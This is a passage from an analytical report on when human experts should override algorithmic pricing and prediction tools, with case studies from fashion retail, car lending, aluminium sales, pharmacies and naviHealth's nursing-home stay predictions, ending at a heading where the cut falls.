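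Zalando has since automated more. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports trials of a newer algorithm against manual pricing during sales events. The algorithm earned about 6% more profit in trials that lasted seven days on average. It now makes most of the algorithmic pricing decisions for the company's sales campaigns, while pricing teams concentrate on strategy. The trials are good evidence that software can beat people at setting thousands of discounts quickly. They compared the algorithm with prices that people set by hand, not with the algorithm's prices after an expert had corrected a few of them, so they do not contradict the earlier finding that some overrides help.

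### Zara: why managers departed from the recommendations

Felipe Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied Zara's clearance sales, which last 10 to 12 weeks, in *Believing in Analytics* (2023). Every week, a model recommended a price for each category of clothing and forecast the revenue that price would bring in. Country managers, each responsible for the markdowns in a whole country, made the final decision.

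In a 2008 pilot in two countries, Zara's pricing model raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' pay depended on the revenue they generated, so the company expected them to follow the model's recommendations without being forced. But in the winter sale of 2010, adherence was only 61% in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% where a franchise partner owned them.

Most of the overrides were price cuts. The median markdown the model recommended in a given week was zero, and the median managers chose was about 20%. Managers were still following the rule they had used before they had the model. They divided a category's remaining stock by its current weekly sales and cut the price if the stock would not sell out before the end of the sale.

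That rule can lose money. Suppose a store has 100 coats left and could sell 60 of them at €40, taking €2,400, or all 100 at €20, taking €2,000. The model would recommend keeping the higher price and leaving 40 coats unsold, which looks like failure to a manager watching the stock figures. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found this pattern in the data. In countries with company-owned stores, each extra week a category would take to sell out raised the probability of an override by 0.9 percentage points and made the average departure from the recommended price about 11% larger.

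Managers of company-owned stores overrode the model more when they had more categories to price, apparently because they merged categories to simplify the job. But franchise managers were slightly more likely to accept the model's prices when they were busy.

In summer 2011 Zara responded by starting to show managers their own revenue as a share of what the stock would have brought in at full price, without restricting overrides. This feedback made no clear difference. A year later Zara added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year, so that managers could judge their current score against it. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in company-owned countries.

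The comparison is reasonable but weaker than a randomised trial, because Zara made the change everywhere at once. The researchers treated the company-owned countries as a control group because managers there had helped to design the new screens and the franchise managers had not, but the new display could have affected both groups. They also report that adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had been least willing to follow the model and fell by 5 among those who had been most willing. Some of that would have happened anyway, because managers with unusually low or high adherence in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

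The study gives fairly good evidence that a better display raised adherence, but only weak evidence that higher adherence raised revenue. Zara's revenue measure was higher overall in the 2013 winter sale than in the 2010 one, as was adherence. But three years had passed, the number of countries in the data had grown from 56 to 84, and the published figures are disguised.

It also did not test whether individual overrides were mistakes. The pilot shows that the model's prices beat the old process overall, but a country manager who knew about a local holiday may have been right to override them. After both changes, average adherence was still below 70%, and nobody knows how many of the remaining overrides were good.

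### Forecasts and loans

People's changes to demand forecasts have also had mixed results. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that these changes improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Reductions usually helped, especially large ones, while increases were more likely to make forecasts worse. This is consistent with a common tendency to be too optimistic about sales. However, these results are about accuracy, and the second car-parts experiment found that higher accuracy does not always mean higher profit.

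Lending is closer to a large purchase, since each decision commits a meaningful sum to one person. In a field experiment by Wang and colleagues, published in *Management Science* in 2025, human evaluators and algorithms assessed loan applications together. According to the journal's *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the combination did better than either alone in all four situations tested. People added most when they noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and overruled it for that reason.

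In the same issue, Balakrishnan and colleagues report laboratory experiments on why overrides so often fail even when people know something useful. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving each the same weight every time. They therefore changed the algorithm's forecast too little when they had valuable private information and too much when they had none. This would explain why the same managers made both profitable and harmful changes in the retail experiments.

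Overrides also change the data a model learns from. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a mathematical study by Maxime Cohen and three co-authors, who show that a manager's price affects later recommendations as well as current sales. Ralf Herbrich made a similar argument at Amazon. A two-week trial like Zalando's would miss most of this effect, whether good or bad.

### What carries over to buying houses

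A company that buys houses has no reason to expect its analysts to produce the 5.77% loss that merchants produced at a car-parts chain, or the 4.92% gain found in the later study.

The managers who discounted clothes at Zalando and Zara were also pushing for volume, whereas Zillow's analysts objected to overpaying. A retailer that cuts a price sells more items but earns less on each, and a house buyer makes the same trade when it raises its offers, as Zillow did with its coded add-ons. Evidence that fashion managers discount too readily is therefore not evidence against an analyst who wants to offer less for a house.

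Experts helped most with new products, where the model had little history and the expert had information that wasn't in the data. A house with an odd layout or a recent zoning change is like a part for a new car. A standard three-bedroom house in a large suburb, the kind iBuyers prefer, is more like a part that has been sold for years. This suggests that routine overrides of the model's prices for ordinary houses are unlikely to add much.

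However, adverse selection makes the comparison less favourable to the model. A shopper rarely knows more about a brake pad or a coat than the shop does, but a homeowner may know about defects and conceal them to make a sale. An ordinary-looking house that the owner is keen to sell may therefore deserve a closer look than its recorded features suggest, and the retail results could understate what an expert would find.

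The method is the part of these experiments that transfers best to home buying. An iBuyer could let its analysts propose changes to final offers as usual, then apply a random half of them. It should compare the two halves by profit per offer, counting declined offers as zero, rather than by profit per house bought. Otherwise the analysts would get no credit when a lower offer kept the company from buying a bad house.

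The experiment would have to be large but feasible. Suppose profit varies by about $30,000 between offers, and the company wants to detect an effect of $4,000, or 1% of a $400,000 house. By the usual rule for such trials, it would need about 900 overrides in each group. If analysts changed one final offer in ten, that would take 18,000 offers. Opendoor bought 4,865 homes in the third quarter of 2026, so it must have made at least that many final offers and could reach 18,000 in under a year at that pace. It would then have to wait for the houses to sell, whereas Zalando had its results in two weeks.

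## Car loans and metal sales: discretion compared with automated prices

Car lenders and metal merchants quote a separate price for each deal, as an iBuyer does for each house, so their staff can use what they learn about the individual customer. Many let staff set the final price within limits, an authority called price discretion.

In car lending, dealers' discretion over rates earned more than the lender's own list of rates, but a simulation suggests that better rates set centrally would have earned even more. In another simulation, software that copied the pricing of an aluminium retailer's salespeople did better than they did on ordinary orders but worse on unusual ones.

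### How car dealers set interest rates

*The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* (Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin) studied a US lender that offered car loans only through dealerships, using records of 2.1 million applications that the lender approved from January 2009 onwards. For each application, the lender assessed the risk of default and sent the dealer a rate. The dealer's finance manager then chose what rate to quote the customer, up to 200 basis points above the lender's. The dealer kept the difference, or paid it if the quote was lower.

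Dealers changed the rate on 60% of loans without a manufacturer's subsidy, where they had real discretion, and raised it about twice as often as they lowered it.

To judge those changes, the researchers had to estimate how customers would have responded to other rates. Comparing high-rate loans with low-rate loans would make customers in general appear to care less about the rate than they do, because dealers quote high rates to customers who seem eager, and eager customers tend to accept.

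Phillips and colleagues corrected for this in two steps. They first predicted each rate from recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit risk and the size of the loan, and from the average rate on similar loans in other regions. They treated the difference between the actual and predicted rates as the dealer's discretion. They then estimated how acceptance depended on the rate, holding that difference constant. For the safest borrowers, they estimated that a 1% increase in the rate (from 5% to 5.05%, for example) reduced acceptance by 1.1%. Without the correction, the estimate was 0.38%.

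They also tried the method on an online lender whose staff had no discretion over rates. The unexplained part of the rate had no clear link with acceptance there, which supports their view that it reflects discretion where staff have it. But the online data came from 2002 to 2004, so the market may have differed.

### What the dealers' discretion earned

The researchers used this estimate of demand to calculate what the lender would have earned at other rates. The last two rows cover only the final 12 months of data, so their actual profit differs from that in the rows above.

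| Rates used | Estimated average profit | Actual average profit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's own rates | $2,632 | $2,888 | −8.9% |
| Rates predicted from recorded facts | $2,562 | $2,888 | −11.3% |
| Optimised rates | $3,150 | $2,626 | +20.0% |
| Optimised rates plus dealers' past adjustments | $3,167 | $2,626 | +20.6% |

The study's finding that discretion raised profit by roughly 9% to 11% comes from the first two rows. Strictly, those rows show how much lower profit is without discretion. As a percentage of that lower profit, the dealers' changes added 9.7% or 12.7%.

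Nearly all of the benefit came from the safest of the lender's five risk groups, for whom dealers raised rates by an average of 69 basis points. For the riskiest group, dealers cut rates by 91 basis points, and the lender would have earned 2.3% more at its own rates. Discretion worked well where the dealer's interests matched the lender's, but Phillips and colleagues suggest that dealers ignored the risk of default because they did not directly bear it.

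The comparison may overstate the benefit of the dealers' discretion, because the lender set its rates knowing that dealers would adjust them. If the lender had planned to allow no changes, it might have set better rates from the start.

### Why the simulated 20% is weaker evidence

To find the optimised rates, the researchers estimated demand from the earlier 65% of the data. For each later loan, a computer then searched for the rate *r* with the highest expected profit:

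*A*(*r*) × [*q* × (*T*(*r*) − *C*) − (1 − *q*) × 0.5 × *C*]

Here *A*(*r*) is the chance that the customer accepts, *q* is the chance that the customer repays, *T*(*r*) is the total of the payments and *C* is the lender's cost of funding the loan. The lender assumed it would lose half of that cost if the customer defaulted. The search could go at most 200 basis points above the lender's original rate.

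Columbia Business School's *Dealing in Data* (2014), a summary published before the final paper, reported a gain over discretion of up to 27%. The final estimate is just under 20%.

No customer received these optimised rates, so their profit is estimated from a model of demand. A search for the most profitable rate tends to favour rates at which the model overestimates how many customers would accept. When the researchers ran the search without correcting for discretion, it recommended an average rate of about 30%. With the correction, the average was a much more plausible 7.7%, compared with the 6.8% that customers actually paid, but errors in the corrected model would still tend to inflate the estimated gain.

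Even with the correction, the best rate was usually above the policy's limit, so the search often returned the limit itself. Much of the estimated gain may therefore come from charging more in general, and less from telling customers apart.

The formula also treats the chance of repayment as the same however high the rate goes. In practice, a higher rate may drive away reliable borrowers, who can get a loan elsewhere, and leave the lender with more of those who will default. This form of adverse selection would reduce the gain. Phillips and colleagues also had no reliable data on competing lenders, and a dealer who could no longer add a markup might send customers to a competitor.

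The estimate of the gains from discretion is the stronger of the two findings because, although it relies on the same demand model, real customers had accepted the prices that performed better.

The last row of the table suggests that discretion adds only 0.65 percentage points once the central rates are good, well within the margin of error. However, the simulation added the dealers' old adjustments to the new rates, and dealers might have made better adjustments if they had seen the better rates. The researchers recommended optimised list prices with a narrower range of local discretion, according to a press release, *Setting prices centrally, w/optimization yields higher profits than local pricing* (2015).

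Centrally set prices can also be poor. The online lender set every rate at headquarters, but the same kind of search found that its rates were too high and that it could have earned 38% more.

In October 2024, a Chinese carmaker fixed the price of one model at 99,800 yuan, about $14,000, while its dealers' staff could still negotiate on every other model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Selling the Haggle* that sales of the model fell by 11.8%. Sales fell even at dealers where the new price was below the old average, so price alone does not explain the drop. The salespeople, who earned commission, appear to have steered customers towards cars on which they could still bargain.

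This study compared about a month of sales with the same dealers' sales a year earlier, without randomisation, and it measured sales, not profit. But a simulation based only on price would have predicted higher sales at the dealers where the car became cheaper. The car-loan simulation also leaves out how salespeople would react.

### Fitting a copy of each salesperson

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, worked with a US aluminium retailer that had no price list. Its 17 salespeople quoted a price for each order from a business client. The researchers used each salesperson's past prices to build a statistical model of how that person set prices, a method called judgmental bootstrapping, rather than trying to calculate the best price.

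1. Collect the salesperson's past prices. The company had 16 months of records, with an average of more than 8,000 pricing decisions per person.
2. Convert each price to a margin, *m* = (*p* − *c*) / *p*, where *p* is the price per pound and *c* is what the company paid for the metal.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the margin from facts the salesperson could see, such as the weight of the order, the market price of aluminium and the client's buying history. It predicts log(*m* / (1 − *m*)), which keeps the margin between 0 and 100%. The result is a set of weights describing how that person usually prices.
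4. Apply the weights to a new order and convert the predicted margin back into a price, *p* = *c* / (1 − *m*).

If the metal cost $1.40 a pound and the predicted margin is 36%, the copy quotes $1.40 / 0.64 = $2.19 a pound.

The regression does not use data on whether clients accepted the past quotes, so it reproduces the salesperson's pricing whether or not that pricing works. It can still earn more than the salesperson because, like Meehl's formulas, it is consistent.

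Suppose an order costs the company $100 to fill, and the chance that the client accepts falls steadily from 100% at a price of $100 to zero at $200. A salesperson who averages $150 by quoting $130 on some days and $170 on others has an expected profit of $21 per quote ($30 × 70% or $70 × 30%). The automated copy of the salesperson quotes $150 every day, for an expected profit of $25 per quote ($50 × 50%).

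The copy loses this advantage if the salesperson had a good reason to vary the price. A salesperson can hear that a client is panicking and may be willing to pay $170, but the copy's data doesn't include this. The copy also repeats any consistent mistake the salesperson makes, such as always quoting $130.

At the aluminium retailer, some of the variation in the salespeople's margins looks like noise. Salespeople quoted lower margins the day after many clients had accepted their prices, although this was no obvious reason to charge the next client less. Margins from the regression models that copied the salespeople also varied less than the salespeople's own, but this is weaker evidence because a regression's predictions nearly always vary less than the data behind them.

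### An eight-day experiment

The company tested the copies on 2,075 quotes, containing 4,142 separately priced items, over eight working days. After the salesperson entered a price as usual, the system randomly assigned the quote to one of two groups. For about 60% of quotes, the salesperson received an email with the copy's price beside their own. For the rest, the email contained only their own price, so both groups had the same prompt to reconsider. In both groups, the salesperson could keep or change the price.

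Gross profit averaged $105.11 per item with the recommendation and $94.16 without it. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer report this as an 11% gain, significant at the 5% level. The gain came from clients accepting more items (50% compared with 43%), not from higher profits on accepted items.

Salespeople mostly did not follow the recommendations. They moved their price towards the copy's on 19% of items, but they made changes in the same direction on 14% of items when they could not see the recommendation. The emails therefore seem to have changed the price of only about one item in 20, which is a small share to produce an 11% gain.

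Clients also accepted more of the items whose prices the salespeople had left unchanged, 52% in the recommendation group and 45% in the other. Even if the recommendations only prompted extra price changes, and clients would otherwise have refused all of those items, removing them from the unchanged group would raise its acceptance rate only from 45% to about 48%. Chance probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, so the true gain may well be below 11%.

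The experiment tested advice that salespeople could ignore. Forcing them to follow it would have raised adherence, but people can be more willing to use software when they can override it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory pricing game in which participants handed more of their pricing to an algorithm when they could override it.

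### Letting a second model choose who sets the price

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer next simulated a hybrid system in which a second model assigned each quote to either a salesperson or the software for pricing. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used facts about the order and the client to predict how much more or less the company would earn at the salesperson's price than at the software's, and the quote went to whichever was predicted to earn more. The company could therefore choose before anyone had priced the order.

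Researchers tested the system on 11,621 quotes from the second half of 2016, using a demand model to estimate which prices clients would have accepted. The random forest assigned 68% of the quotes to the software and 32% to people.

| Who sets the price | Expected profit | Gain over salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | $2,417,149 | – |
| Their copies | $2,536,058 | +4.9% |
| Hybrid | $2,606,208 | +7.8% |

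The hybrid earned 2.8% more than the copies alone on these totals, although the paper's text gives 3.1%. Like the gains from optimised car-loan rates, these gains are simulated and depend on a demand model.

People tended to do better on quotes with several items, and on orders whose weight or cost per pound was unusually high or low. In an earlier version of the research, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, Karlinsky Shichor (2018) found that human judgement was also best for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. Such orders have few precedents for a copy to learn from, as do the new car parts on which merchants' overrides were profitable.

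The researchers also tried a simpler rule that compared the salesperson's price with the automated one and used the salesperson's only when the two were far apart. It earned 6.7% more than the salespeople alone, which fits Meehl's broken-leg argument. But the rule saves little labour, because the salesperson still has to price every order.

The hybrid's advantage depended on the salespeople's expertise, which the company's chief executive rated as higher or lower for most of them. Replacing the less expert group with automated copies of them raised expected profit by $14.85 per quote, compared with $5.21 for the more expert group. Returning some quotes to the salespeople then added $9.17 for the more expert group and $3.42 for the less expert group.

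The random forest can learn which kinds of order people price well, but it has no information about whether a particular client is desperate, so it would probably send a desperate client's ordinary order to the software. In the experiment, a salesperson who had just spoken to the client could still act on that conversation.

### A pharmacy chain that gave managers more freedom

Judgmental bootstrapping removes inconsistency, but discretion can also produce errors that many people share. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (Liang, Wang and Li, 2024) studied a Chinese pharmacy chain whose headquarters normally set all prices. From September to December 2018, the chain let the managers of ten stores price 48 non-prescription drugs within fixed limits. The managers earned a share of their store's revenue, so they had a reason to price well.

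They changed little for two months, then raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7% relative to similar drugs that headquarters still priced. The number sold fell by 7.5%. The study also reports that revenue from these drugs fell by 28.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures because together they imply a fall of about 2%. The evidence that revenue fell is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the fall.

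Liang and colleagues suggest that one cause was salience bias, the tendency to give most weight to whatever is easiest to see. A manager sees the higher price at once but doesn't see the customers who go elsewhere. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, participants raised prices more when they had to click to see information about competition and demand.

Experience seemed to help, as managers who had worked for the chain longer than the median of 80 months caused no significant loss of sales or revenue. Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024) reports that Wang, one of the researchers, recommends training managers and labelling products whose customers are especially sensitive to price.

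Wang also said that letting managers change prices without constraints "almost always leads to worse outcomes". But the pharmacy managers had limits, and so did the car dealers, who improved on the lender's rates. Managers also err in different directions. Those at Zalando and Zara were too ready to cut prices, while the pharmacy managers raised them too far. A company therefore needs to measure its own staff's errors before correcting for them.

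### When the experts leave

A copy can preserve some of a salesperson's knowledge. One salesperson at the aluminium retailer said that staff avoided pricing absent colleagues' quotes because it took too long, and that the copy's recommendations would help. In Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024), Netzer suggests using copies temporarily during leave or staff changes. A model can also combine several salespeople's knowledge. In the simulation, one that partly pooled all the salespeople's pricing habits earned 1.6% more than the individual copies.

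But a copy keeps the rules its expert used when the researchers fitted it, so it can go out of date quickly. The aluminium retailer was raising its margins during the study. To keep the copies current in the simulation, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer scaled the copies' prices for the second half of 2016 using the average margins from those same months. A company that had already replaced its salespeople would not have had these figures, because they came from the salespeople's own pricing. The copies' 4.9% advantage therefore depended partly on salespeople continuing to set prices.

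The researchers say that the company will occasionally need to re-run the model to update it. Under the hybrid system, the model would set the prices for about two thirds of new quotes, and refitting it to those would only reproduce its existing rules. The other third would contain new human judgement, but mostly about unusual orders.

Software that learns from customers' decisions, as the car-loan model did, has less of this problem because customers keep accepting and refusing quotes after the experts have gone. But the software still needs some variation in prices to learn from, and it lacks the private information that an expert could have collected.

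The remaining staff may also lose skill. New salespeople presumably learn on ordinary orders, which the hybrid would give to the software, and the pharmacy results suggest that inexperience is expensive. Salespeople did not seem to learn consistency from the copies' recommendations either, since their initial prices came no closer to the copies' over the eight days. Eight days is too short to measure a gradual loss of expertise. A company could guard against that loss by sending a small random share of ordinary quotes to people, which would give them practice and provide new prices for the copy to learn from.

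### From selling to buying

These were all sellers' decisions. An aluminium retailer loses an order if it quotes too high and earns less if it quotes too low. It knows what it paid for the metal, so it can avoid selling at a loss. A company buying a house to resell doesn't know the resale price when it makes an offer, so it can lose money on the purchase, and adverse selection makes a loss more likely.

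Consistency may therefore be worth more to a buyer than to a seller. In the earlier example of 100 homes, random errors of $20,000 either way led to an average overpayment of $10,000. If inconsistent reviewers caused those errors, a copy that always made the reviewers' average offer, which was the homes' true value, would have removed the overpayment. But if the reviewers were consistently $20,000 too optimistic, the copy would overpay by $20,000 on every home it bought.

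A metal salesperson mainly wants private information about what the client will pay, while a house buyer's analyst also needs to know what is wrong with the house. Choosing what to buy is also a skill. Fei Li (2025) uses a model of the used-car market and finds that dealers earn higher prices partly because they select better cars. The lending and aluminium studies measured how well people set prices, so they do not show what an expert adds by refusing a bad purchase.

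A hybrid system for houses would also need different information, such as inspection results and how eager the owner was to sell. If it looked only at size, age and location, it would let the software price an ordinary house with a hidden damp problem.

The car dealers offered risky borrowers low rates to complete sales, and the lender bore most of the loss when a borrower defaulted. An analyst who earns a bonus for each house the company buys has a similar incentive to approve high offers, because the company takes the loss at resale.

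## naviHealth: care staff held close to a predicted length of stay

A health insurer that pays for a patient's nursing home stay is buying days of care. The company naviHealth manages such stays for insurers. It used a model called nH Predict, which estimated the number of days each patient would need rather than a price. Staff could argue for more days, but the company gave them targets for keeping stays close to the estimate.

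The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to traditional Medicare. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they keep more money when members use less care. The insurers must still cover the same basic services as traditional Medicare, which typically allows up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. In 2022 a nursing home stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

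Most public evidence about the targets comes from Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT who obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020 for $2.5 billion. naviHealth also worked for Humana and smaller insurers. UnitedHealth renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

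### From a predicted stay to a payment denial

A naviHealth case manager entered the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other medical problems into nH Predict, and answered questions such as how much help the patient needed to eat or use the toilet. nH Predict compared the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million and produced an expected length of stay and a discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it predicted a 17-day stay.

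The case manager told the patient and the nursing home about the tentative date at the first visit. As the date approached, the case manager reviewed the patient's progress and either asked for more days or recommended that payment stop. A naviHealth physician made the final decision, which the patient could appeal.

The prediction reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave early because they cannot pay. An average is also little help in judging how long a patient who develops pneumonia in the second week needs to stay.

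Still, several former employees found that the tool helped them understand what care a patient was likely to need. Nursing homes had long had a financial reason to keep patients too long, and going home sooner reduces the risk of infection. The employees objected mainly to how managers used the prediction after UnitedHealth bought the company.

### The 3% and 1% targets

On 14 November 2023 Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth's target for case managers was to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and less than 1% in 2023. The company calculated the figure across patients, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay 101 days in total. If one of them needed five extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early to meet the target.

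The 2023 target counted short stays, in which patients quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If naviHealth had previously left them out, the target tightened less than the two percentages suggest, because short stays offset long ones. Under the 2023 target, a case manager's score would also have improved when a patient deteriorated and soon went back to hospital.

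Even so, a 1% limit is very strict for an individual case manager. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but actual stays vary around a 17-day prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. Someone with 50 discharges a month would exceed the limit in about 44% of months by chance alone. To meet it reliably, the case manager would have to get patients out earlier than predicted.

naviHealth did not deny that the target existed. A spokesperson said that it rested on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that supervisors responded to a miss by looking into the reasons. But one document listed it among a case manager's own performance goals, and a presentation to staff tracked a group's results against it month by month.

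The evidence that staff were penalized for missing the target is weaker. Former employees said that missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal, and that managers questioned whether people who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her case does not show that naviHealth fired anyone for longer stays alone.

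### Who made the decision

UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that medical directors made all decisions to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool was a guide for families and care providers. In *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predicted stays "are estimates only". Nothing in STAT's reporting suggests that software issued denials without a physician.

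However, the physicians depended on the case managers, who assembled the records and decided whether to ask for more days. Suppose 30 of 100 patients need a longer stay and the physician grants half of all requests. If case managers ask for all 30, 15 patients get more days. If the target discourages them from asking for more than 10, only 5 patients get more days, even though the physician is no stricter. Amazon's targets similarly discouraged its buyers from changing orders, without forbidding it.

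Some case managers asked physicians to approve longer stays, but the physicians refused. In 2021 employees complained that reviewers had ended payment for patients who needed more days of intravenous antibiotics. One supervisor told them that a particular physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it trained physicians to read the full file and was unaware of these complaints.

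Intravenous treatment is a good example of Meehl's broken leg. It is a definite fact about one patient, and Medicare counts it as skilled care, so overriding an estimate that ends before the treatment does requires no subtle clinical judgement. A nursing home association described a patient whose stay nH Predict estimated at 13.2 days, although the prescribed intravenous medicine was due to continue for 16 days after that.

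A training document told case managers that if a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave, they should reply that the prediction already accounted for severity and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" Meehl would have approved of the question, since experts often make too many exceptions to statistical predictions. naviHealth said the question was meant to draw out evidence. It serves that purpose only if a good answer can change the decision without counting against the person who accepts it.

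naviHealth's records could test the company's account. If clinicians decided independently, payment denials should be spread out around the predicted dates, with many patients staying well beyond them. A cluster of denials just after the predicted date would suggest that the date was driving the decisions. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a broken shoulder, had a prediction of 16.6 days, and her insurer ended payment on the 17th. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". One case cannot establish a pattern, but Ross and Herman also reported that naviHealth told staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date.

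### What Senate staff found about denials

In October 2024 the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published denial rates for the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. The table shows the share of requests for nursing home care that each insurer initially denied.

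| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

For UnitedHealthcare, this was an increase from about 3,000 denials to 34,000. The staff linked the increase to naviHealth, which managed these requests throughout 2022. But UnitedHealthcare's denial rate had already tripled by 2020, before naviHealth took over the work. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS denied a larger share of requests than either insurer throughout. These figures aren't enough to attribute UnitedHealthcare's increase to nH Predict.

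The figures also cover requests to enter a nursing home, whereas the targets concerned how long patients stayed. UnitedHealthcare said that nH Predict did not decide admissions. The Senate staff cited STAT's articles on the pressure to follow predictions, so their report does not independently confirm the targets.

### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is necessary based on each patient's circumstances, and has barred them from relying on software that ignores those circumstances. The Medicare agency told Ross and Herman that an algorithm may help predict the length of a stay, but its prediction alone can't justify ending payment. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

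The rule clearly forbids stopping payment just because day 17 has arrived. It is harder to apply when a clinician reassesses the patient while trying to meet a 1% target, because the file may contain an individual assessment even if the target influenced its conclusion. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations complained that the agency had not explained how insurers should keep predictions from influencing these assessments, and recommended rules to prevent it.

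Removing the penalty for departing from the prediction would address the problem more directly than removing the prediction's influence entirely, which would waste a tool that some clinicians found useful.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Patients' families sued on the day STAT reported the targets. Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026). The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of medical professionals. The company denies this.

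On 13 February 2025 a federal judge let the contract claims against UnitedHealth proceed and dismissed several others because federal law overrides them (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). The remaining claims depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court might find that UnitedHealth kept that promise by having a physician sign the decisions, even if the physician nearly always followed the prediction.

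The lawsuit could reveal much more about the targets. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the families documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. UnitedHealth must also hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not the source code or data. The court did not resolve whether the tool decided coverage.

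The families also claim that members paid too much for their plans, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). UnitedHealth responded by asking to add a filed-rate defence, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the change on 1 September in its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

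No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and the case is still a proposed class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The September order invited proposals for new deadlines, so those dates may have moved.

### What a 90% reversal rate can show

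The families allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to Potter and AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. If 0.2% of denials led to an appeal, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%.

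People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the reversal rate can be much higher than the error rate. In the invented example below, half of the wrongly denied patients appeal, but only 2% of the others do.

| | Denials | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 130 | 65 | 65 |
| Correct denials | 870 | 17 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 82 | 65 |

A government inspector reviewed a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 and found that 13% of the denials were wrong, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Appeals succeed 79% of the time, but the inspector's sample is better evidence of the error rate because it includes denials that nobody appealed. The sample covered many insurers and kinds of care, so it does not give an error rate for naviHealth.

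The bias could also run the other way, because the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and the least ability to pursue them. A hospital executive told Ross and Herman that for dying patients "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary". A reversal also does not always prove that the first reviewer misjudged the evidence, since the nursing home may have sent better records later.

Winning an appeal sometimes gave a patient only a few more days of care. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records immediately after a patient won, so the review could start again. naviHealth said it issued repeat denials when an obstacle to going home had been resolved, or when it disagreed with the appeal decision. A patient who won two appeals and lost the third would still have to leave, though the statistics would include two reversals.

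Even a correct error rate for denials would not be nH Predict's error rate, because it would leave out patients who received all the days they needed and those whose predicted stay was too long. A high reversal rate is a good reason to audit a random sample of denials, but it can't replace that audit.

### Errors the buyer does not pay for

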